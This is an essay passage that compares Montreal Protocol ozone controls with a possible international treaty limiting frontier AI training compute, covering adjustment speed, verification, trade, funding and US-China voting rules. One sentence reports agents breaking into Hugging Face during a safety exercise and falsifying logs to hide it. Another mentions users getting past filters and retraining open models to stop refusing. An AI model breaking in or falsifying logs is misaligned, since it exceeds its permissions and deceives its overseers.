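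Faster adjustments cannot solve this problem indefinitely. As the threshold falls, inspectors have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett also concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need to restrict some research. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours severe limits, but the arithmetic is the same for any control that relies on a compute threshold.

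### Ways to shorten the delay

| Shortcut | Time from proposal to effect | What the parties give up |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary meeting | Up to 14 months, with no wait for the yearly meeting | Staff time and travel money, which small governments lack |
| 60 days' notice and a 90-day wait | About 7 months | Time to check the evidence and consult at home |
| Cuts scheduled in advance | No new proposal needed | Accuracy, if the forecast is wrong |
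| Automatic trigger | As long as the test takes | Control over each decision |
| Temporary limit from a small council | Days | An equal vote while the limit lasts |

Under Article 11 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, any party can request an extraordinary meeting, which goes ahead if a third of the parties (66 of 198) support it within six months. The parties have held such meetings to settle methyl bromide exemptions and, as UNEP's document on the 2016 proposals shows, during the talks on HFCs. Proposals would still need six months' notice. In the example above, a government could request a meeting and circulate its proposal in June 2027, the parties could meet in December, and the limit would take effect in August 2028 instead of July 2029.

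With the shorter notice periods in the illustrative clause, an adjustment would take 210 days if the Depositary took 60 days to notify the parties, as it did in 1995–96. If efficiency improved three- to sixfold a year, it would improve 1.9- to 2.8-fold in that time, compared with 3.6- to 8.1-fold over fourteen months. The shorter notice would mainly burden governments without their own AI institute, which would have two months to decide whether to believe the panel.

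The Protocol schedules cuts years in advance. For most non-Article 5 parties, the HFC limit was 90% of the baseline from 2019 and 60% from 2024, and it will fall to 30% in 2029, 20% in 2034 and 15% in 2036 without another vote. An AI treaty could divide its threshold by three every year, taking it from 10²⁶ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, that threshold would be eight times too high. If it improved only twofold, the threshold would be more than three times too low and would ban models that posed no new danger. The limit would also tighten unless enough parties voted to stop it, so opponents of a cut would need a majority, rather than its supporters.

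A treaty could include automatic triggers, which would lower the threshold or require stronger safeguards as soon as any model passed a listed test. The parties would then rely heavily on the test. Suppose the trigger had been a time horizon of three hours (180 minutes). METR originally estimated 138 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 but revised this to 214 minutes in January 2026, mainly because it had changed its set of tasks. The revision would have set off the trigger even though the model was the same. An eight-hour trigger would have been hard to apply to Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimate was below eight hours but whose margin of error extended well above it. Developers would also have little reason to help testers get the best performance from a model if a high score would bring tighter rules.

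A small council could impose a temporary limit within days. Two of the draft treaties allow emergency limits to last thirty days, which would be too short if the whole membership had to confirm them, because even the faster procedure above takes about seven months. The limit would have to last that long or be renewable. An expiry date protects states that had no say, and Cihon and colleagues list such "sunset clauses" among the ways to keep institutions adaptable. But Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to end may use the time to prepare. For example, a company could buy chips during the seven months and start a large training run the day after the limit lapsed.

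Willing states could also apply a change before it bound them. The joint proposal from Canada, Mexico and the United States in the HFC talks included an article on "provisional application", the legal term for this. If the United States and China both applied a new limit early under an AI treaty, it could cover most leading developers before it became binding. But neither would want to go first without proof that the other was complying.

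A treaty could combine several of these shortcuts. Scheduled cuts would account for expected efficiency gains, temporary limits would address surprises, and the parties could correct both by ordinary adjustment. The full membership would still make the lasting decisions, but delays would matter less because some limit would already be in force.

### Quick decisions and quick compliance

The ozone parties often decided quickly and then gave industry years to comply. In 1995 they set a methyl bromide ban for non-Article 5 parties that was more than fourteen years away, and the earlier date in the 1997 United Nations notice still left more than seven years. The ban on new halons came unusually quickly, starting thirteen months after the Copenhagen meeting.

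Long deadlines suited these chemicals. Manufacturers had to redesign products and rebuild factories, and farmers had to learn other ways to control pests. An extra year of production did more damage, but the parties could still reduce the total damage by acting the following year.

A lower training threshold needs much less preparation, because a developer complies by not starting a run. It does not have to invent a substitute or spend years changing its equipment, and it could still use its data centres to run existing models. It may lose a great deal of money, which is a reason to compensate it or let it finish a run already under way. New safeguards take longer because engineers have to build and test them, so a deadline of several months makes sense.

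Late compliance could also do more lasting harm. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a company trained a dangerous model before a limit took effect, it could delete the model but could hardly prove to a rival state that no copy remained. Barnett therefore considers developing or releasing such a model almost impossible to reverse.

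Controls on training therefore need both quick decisions and quick compliance. Speed matters less for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can add a filter later and protect people from then on. Once the developer has published the model's files, it cannot force users to install the filter.

### The risk of acting too fast

Quick decisions are more likely to be wrong. Infobae reports that METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks in 2026, and that their understanding of what might slow progress changed several times. A treaty panel with 60 days might have reported its first view. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders could not check the conclusion. Governments asked to vote quickly on such a report would have to trust its writers.

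A mistake in setting one limit could make later limits harder to adopt. Cihon and colleagues argue that the public failure of a leading AI institution could undermine confidence in later and better proposals. If the parties had relied on the benchmark trend, and internal company data had then shown that AI systems were much less capable than the trend suggested, governments that had accepted heavy burdens might reject the next proposed limit.

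Supporters of fast decisions can reply that the parties can loosen a limit through the same procedure, as the ozone parties did in Quito in 2018. A limit that was too strict would then cause a delay, whereas one that was too loose could allow the release of a model that nobody could recall.

Loosening a limit takes as long as tightening one, so under the Protocol's ordinary rules a mistaken limit would stay in force for at least a year after someone proposed to correct it. Just over a third of the parties voting could also block the correction, and some might do so because the limit held back a competitor. People who doubt that AI models could cause a catastrophe will also give more weight to the medicines and other benefits lost during that year. A treaty could make mistaken limits less likely to last by having any limit adopted under the fast procedure expire after a year unless the parties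 renewed it.

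## Do the conditions that let ozone controls tighten exist for frontier AI?

Some of these conditions exist for frontier AI, but the hardest to create are missing. The ozone parties could keep tightening their limits because governments agreed on the harm, companies had other products to sell, and few factories made the chemicals. Outsiders could check the results with air samples, states that stayed out risked losing trade, and poorer states got money and extra time. Frontier AI also depends on a few companies, and governments can restrict the chips it needs. But no outside measurement can expose a secret training run the way air samples exposed illegal CFCs, and neither the United States nor China has offered to be bound by a vote it could lose.

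### Agreement on the harm

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The proof came over the following months, from aircraft flights through the hole and from a NASA-led review of ozone records in March 1988. Later that month DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs. The adjustments of 1990 and 1992 therefore rested on firmer agreement than the original treaty did.

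The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), puts more weight on American self-interest. The Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that limits on CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at more than $1 trillion even if no other country acted. The United States therefore had reason to cut its own production whatever its rivals did.

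No government has a comparable estimate for AI, and people disagree about what the harm is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the risks into deliberate misuse, systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and damage to society such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power. It cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which fit no single category. A compute threshold might reduce the first two kinds of risk but would do little about unemployment caused by models already on sale.

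The American and Chinese leaders accept that AI poses some danger. On 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Chinese state media reported that President Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

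Accidents offer the most obvious common ground. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Brookings researcher Kyle Chan gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In a milder incident of this kind in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

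Shared fear of accidents may be enough for a first treaty, since the ozone parties also started with incomplete evidence and a modest limit, but it may not be enough for a strict treaty. Releasing CFCs never gave a country an advantage over its rivals. A model that can break into foreign computer networks does, so a government could still want to build one first even if it were convinced that such a model is dangerous.

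### What could companies sell instead?

DuPont shelved its research on CFC substitutes around 1980 because CFCs were cheap and nothing forced customers to switch. It resumed the work in 1986, when new regulation looked likely. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) describes the same change across the industry. Once companies saw that controls were coming, they stopped resisting and looked for alternatives they could sell.

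Arguably, frontier AI has no substitute, because its value and its danger come from the same ability. A refrigerator needs a fluid that evaporates and condenses at convenient temperatures, but the fluid doesn't have to contain chlorine, so chemists could design refrigerants without it. A model that can find security flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief, and a developer that removed this ability would make the model useless to the bank for that work.

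Most customers, however, are not buying the dangerous abilities. A law firm that wants summaries of contracts does not need a model that can help design a virus. Some useful systems are also narrow by design. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot plan a cyberattack.

Developers can also sell a general model with filters that block harmful answers. Such a model resembles an HCFC, a less harmful stopgap. But users can sometimes get past the filters, as in Finke's example, and anyone who has the model's files can retrain it to stop refusing, whereas nobody could turn the HCFC in a refrigerator back into a CFC.

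Whether substitutes could replace frontier models is better judged by what customers would buy under a limit than by their present preference for the most capable models. Refrigerator makers preferred CFCs in 1985, before the Montreal Protocol limited them. Substitution looks plausible for office work and much of science, but least plausible for AI research and military planning, where buyers want the most general ability available.

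The producers' incentives differ too. DuPont could expect to charge more for its new chemicals, and few competitors could make them. A leading AI developer whose models were limited to last year's level of ability would be selling something that many smaller companies could match. It would have more reason to resist tighter controls than DuPont had, unless the treaty also rewarded something it did unusually well, such as building safeguards.

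### How many producers are there?

Only 15 companies made ozone-depleting chemicals when concern about the ozone hole began, by one count the Stimson Center cites. The United States accounted for about a third of world CFC production and consumption. Negotiators could therefore reach most of the industry through a few governments.

Frontier AI is about as concentrated. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed a White House accord with President Trump, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Five of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) train advanced models, and the sixth, Nvidia, designs the chips that most developers use. Most of the other developers of such models are a handful of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Chip production is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese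 company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

The accord shows that a government can get most of its country's frontier developers to join one agreement, but they have so far had to promise little. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Unlike the ozone parties' controls, it does not limit how much a company can produce.

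Frontier AI production may not stay concentrated. China and India were minor producers of ozone-depleting substances in 1987 and later became major ones, but that took years of factory building. In AI, the number of producers depends on where the compute threshold is set. By Scher and colleagues' count, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would cover many developers well behind the frontier. Chinese policy could also widen access. The Daily Jagran reported that Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies as an alternative to costly Western systems.

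### How air samples exposed illegal CFC-11

After CFC-11 production was phased out in 2010, old foam and refrigerators kept leaking the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk each year. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that its concentration in remote air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. The paper estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although the parties were reporting almost no production.

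A global average cannot show where emissions come from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) combined measurements from a South Korean island and a Japanese island with wind models. It traced at least 40% to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) also traced emissions to illegal production and use in China. The Chinese government then acted against the violations, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

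The scientists did not need China's permission to trace the emissions, because wind carried the gas to monitoring stations in neighbouring countries. The location of those stations was lucky. The same factories would have been much harder to locate if they had been upwind of an ocean or an unmonitored region. Even with these stations, scientists discovered the rise in emissions about six years after it began.

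### The missing HFC-23

Measurement has worked less well for HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. Parties to the Kigali Amendment must destroy as much of it as practicable. According to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, global emissions fell from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, but the 2023 figure was five times what countries had reported for 2021. Emissions from eastern China, the region that produces the most HCFC-22, were also well above the reported figures. The study found that other possible sources probably explained only a small part of the difference.

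The gap of 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year between the expert panels' estimates is large in climate terms. The Protocol gives HFC-23 a global warming potential of 14,800, so the gap is equivalent to 142 to 197 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The panels told the parties that reported and measured emissions had diverged widely since 2015, the year the market for carbon credits that had paid factories to destroy HFC-23 ended. TEAP mentioned the coincidence but called any link speculative, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

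The parties have responded weakly. In November 2025 some delegates questioned the point of requesting yet another update. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* called for more transparency from the companies that make fluorinated chemicals. A year later in Kigali, the parties encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis. The Ozone Secretariat reported that they took no decision on new monitoring stations because they could not agree on how the stations would operate in host countries. Governments can evidently know for years that the reports are wrong without forcing anyone to correct them.

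### What independent check could AI have?

Training a model uses chips and electricity, though it puts no distinctive gas into the air. The 30-day run on 10,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would draw roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes, if each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling. Outsiders could spot a site of that size from satellite images of its buildings and cooling equipment, or from its connection to the grid.

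Overhead images could not reliably distinguish a data centre that trains a forbidden model from one that answers customers' questions with an existing model, because the two look much the same. Detection would also be harder at lower compute thresholds, because a prohibited training run would need less hardware. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week while drawing about 22 kilowatts, and they could sit in an ordinary office building.

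| Possible check | Needs the state's consent? | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Mostly no | Large data centres | What the chips are doing |
| Records of chip sales | Partly, because other countries make most of the chips | How many chips a country has bought | Smuggled or home-made chips |
| Tests of released models | No | Abilities that do not fit the declared compute | Models that a developer keeps secret |
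| Inspection inside data centres | Yes | Whether a declared run matches the equipment | Sites nobody has declared |
| Reports of incidents | No, if the victim is abroad | Some misuse and accidents | Models that have caused no visible harm |

Testing released models comes closest to the atmospheric method, since both infer the cause from the result. If a company declared 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that performed like rivals trained with ten times as much compute, inspectors would have reason to investigate. But the company could reply, perhaps truthfully, that it had found a better training method. Atmospheric scientists do not face that ambiguity, because a new manufacturing technique cannot explain CFC-11 in the air when reported production is near zero.

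Inspection would give firmer evidence but would be harder for governments to accept. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American co-operation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that countries need considerable trust to share complex safety technology because each risks exposing sensitive information. Inspectors checking AI development might see military work or a company's most valuable methods, whereas no one can learn how a Chinese foam factory works from an air sample taken on a Japanese island.

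The Protocol has always relied mainly on reports from governments, backed by some checking. A committee of ten parties reviews the reports and names countries that break the rules, and the Stimson Center regards this naming as the main pressure to comply. An AI treaty could start the same way, but a single undetected training run might produce the model that the treaty was meant to prevent. The extra CFC-11, by contrast, did limited damage each year, and the world could stop the emissions and recover.

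### Cutting off states that stay out

As more states joined the Protocol, its ban on trade with non-parties left the remaining non-parties with fewer suppliers and customers. The Stimson Center calls the threat of lost trade a significant incentive to join. Because states also gained money and technology by joining, it is hard to say how much the threat achieved alone. The Kigali Amendment will be a clearer test because its ban on HFC trade with non-parties begins only in 2033. In November 2026 Rwanda's environment minister was still urging African holdouts to ratify, allAfrica reported. If many states ratify just before 2033, that would suggest that the ban influences their decisions.

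The United States already restricts AI trade with China. It tightened its limits on advanced chip exports just before the Shenzhen summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Unlike the Protocol's trade restrictions, these limits are not ones China can end by joining a safety agreement. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept chip controls out of the talks when they proposed the system in September.

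"Chips for Peace," a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, would make the restriction conditional. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict other states' access to essential inputs. China would then have something to gain by joining. But the United States would have to sell China, its main rival, chips that it now withholds for security reasons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the restrictions would continue.

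Supporters of the current export controls argue that they preserve the American lead, which gives the United States something to bargain with. But the controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and once it succeeds, threatening to withhold chips will no longer work. Trade limits would work better against countries without such an industry. Even these countries could rent computing power abroad or download a published model, which customs officers cannot seize as they can a cylinder of CFC-12.

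### Would money and later deadlines help?

China and India had little reason to join the original Protocol, which would have required them to give up cheap refrigerants because of damage that richer countries had mostly caused. The promise of the Multilateral Fund helped to persuade them. Donors had contributed about $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center. Donors cannot decide alone how the Fund spends the money, because its executive committee has seven members from Article 5 parties and seven from other parties, and its decisions need a majority of each group.

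The first results from the Kigali Amendment are also encouraging. Almost all parties have met their initial HFC targets, and world production and consumption fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). By then the Fund had approved first-stage plans for 91 countries, worth $174.5 million. In Article 5 parties the decline began in 2023, a year before most of them had to freeze consumption. Funding may have helped, but some countries may also have bought unusually large amounts of HFCs in 2020–2022, the years that set their baselines.

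Most poor countries have no frontier AI developers to compensate and mainly want access to the technology. Xi has offered to help developing countries build their AI capacity and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". A treaty fund could pay for computing time, local testing institutes and the use of permitted models in schools or hospitals. This would give many governments a reason to join, and most would give up very little in return.

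China is the harder state to persuade. As an Article 5 party, it received money to close its CFC factories, but in AI it is competing for the lead. The $695 million agreed for the ozone fund for 2027–2029 would not pay for one of the largest AI data centres. China would want security guarantees, chips or equal status, which a fund cannot provide.

The Protocol's later deadlines for developing countries would work poorly in an AI treaty. When a developing country kept using CFCs for ten more years, the extra damage was roughly proportional to the amount it used. But if one country could lawfully train models above the threshold for ten more years, a company could build its data centre there and produce a model that affected everyone. An AI treaty could safely give poorer states more time to set up inspectorates or file reports, but giving them a later date for the training limit itself would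 let developers avoid the limit by moving there.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe talks on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese government calls it AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it.

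The incident channel will need a lot of work before it is useful. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. That threshold would be a small matter to negotiate, and it would test whether the two states can agree on any number.

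Bessent described somewhat wider plans on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting nine days later, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

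These are promises to talk, warn and show restraint, and none of them limits training or gives other states a say. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought even the modest September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

At the Asia-Pacific summit on the day he met Xi, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi has sounded more favourable to international rules, telling a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" rather than a solo performance by one country. But he could support co-operation without agreeing that other states may overrule China on a particular training run.

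Governments can change their positions. The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation, yet it backed a strong ozone treaty. Both countries have also ratified the Kigali Amendment, so a majority could already bind them to a tighter HFC limit. They accepted that risk for refrigerants, where losing a vote would cost some companies money, but they think losing a vote on AI could mean losing military superiority.

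### Which voting rule could they accept?

Suppose that 60 states, including the United States and China, belong to an AI treaty and all of them vote. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their data and China about 15%. Their data covered only a minority of the world's large AI clusters, so the shares are rough. With those shares, three possible rules work out as follows:

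| An adjustment needs | Can the US block it alone? | Can China block it alone? | How many of the other 58 could block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the states | No | No | 21 |
| Two-thirds of the states, with at least half of the computing power | Yes | No | 21 |
| Two-thirds of the states, including both the US and China | Yes | Yes | 21 |

The first rule treats all countries equally, so smaller ones would probably see it as the fairest. It would also let 40 countries with almost no AI industry shut down training in the two that do most of it. Either of those two could respond by leaving, and the treaty would then control very little frontier AI.

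The second rule copies the Protocol's 1987 test, which counted consumption. No country held half of the total in 1987, but today the United States would have a permanent veto, while China could be outvoted. If the parties raised the requirement to more than 85% of computing power, China could also block changes, but not if its share fell to 14%. Each country would then have a reason to build more data centres to protect its vote, contrary to the treaty's purpose.

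China would probably reject the second rule, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946. The plan would have put dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body and removed the great powers' veto over punishing violators. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to refuse any AI arrangement that locks in one country's lead.

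Giving both the United States and China a veto has a better record. Amendments to the Non-Proliferation Treaty need the approval of every nuclear-weapon state that belongs to it, and the nuclear powers did join. A veto for both countries is also the only one of the three rules that fits what they have done in 2026. But an AI treaty with this rule could tighten only as far as the more reluctant of the two would allow.

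Scheduled cuts would require a smaller concession from both countries. They would have to accept the timetable at the outset, but neither would have to accept being outvoted later. A scheduled cut could be stopped only if both agreed, so either could keep the timetable in place by using its veto.

### Does a precedent have to match?

The critics whom Hatz reviews argue that nuclear treaties are a poor model for AI because AI is general-purpose and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly. Most of these objections also apply to using the ozone treaties as a model. CFCs were a short list of known chemicals with known uses, and their ozone-depleting potentials did not increase rapidly as AI capabilities do.

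Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ. Hatz reviewed 43 works on AI and nuclear technology and found that writers often use the nuclear case to learn what will not work, or to make ambitious ideas seem thinkable. The ozone case is useful in both ways. Its later deadlines show what an AI treaty should avoid, and its adjustments show that states have accepted a rule that many diplomats would have thought unrealistic.

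Another reply is that several of the conditions for success did not exist when governments signed the Protocol in 1987. The parties created the Multilateral Fund in 1990 and agreed on procedures for handling breaches in 1992, and companies developed many of the substitutes only because they expected a ban.

That reply works for money, trade rules and some substitutes, because governments can create them. It doesn't work for the trace that CFCs leave in the air, which comes from their chemistry, or for spray cans' lack of military value. For AI, the closest equivalent to that trace would be a reliable way to verify how chips are used without exposing a company's secrets. Governments could pay engineers to develop and test one before agreeing on any limit.
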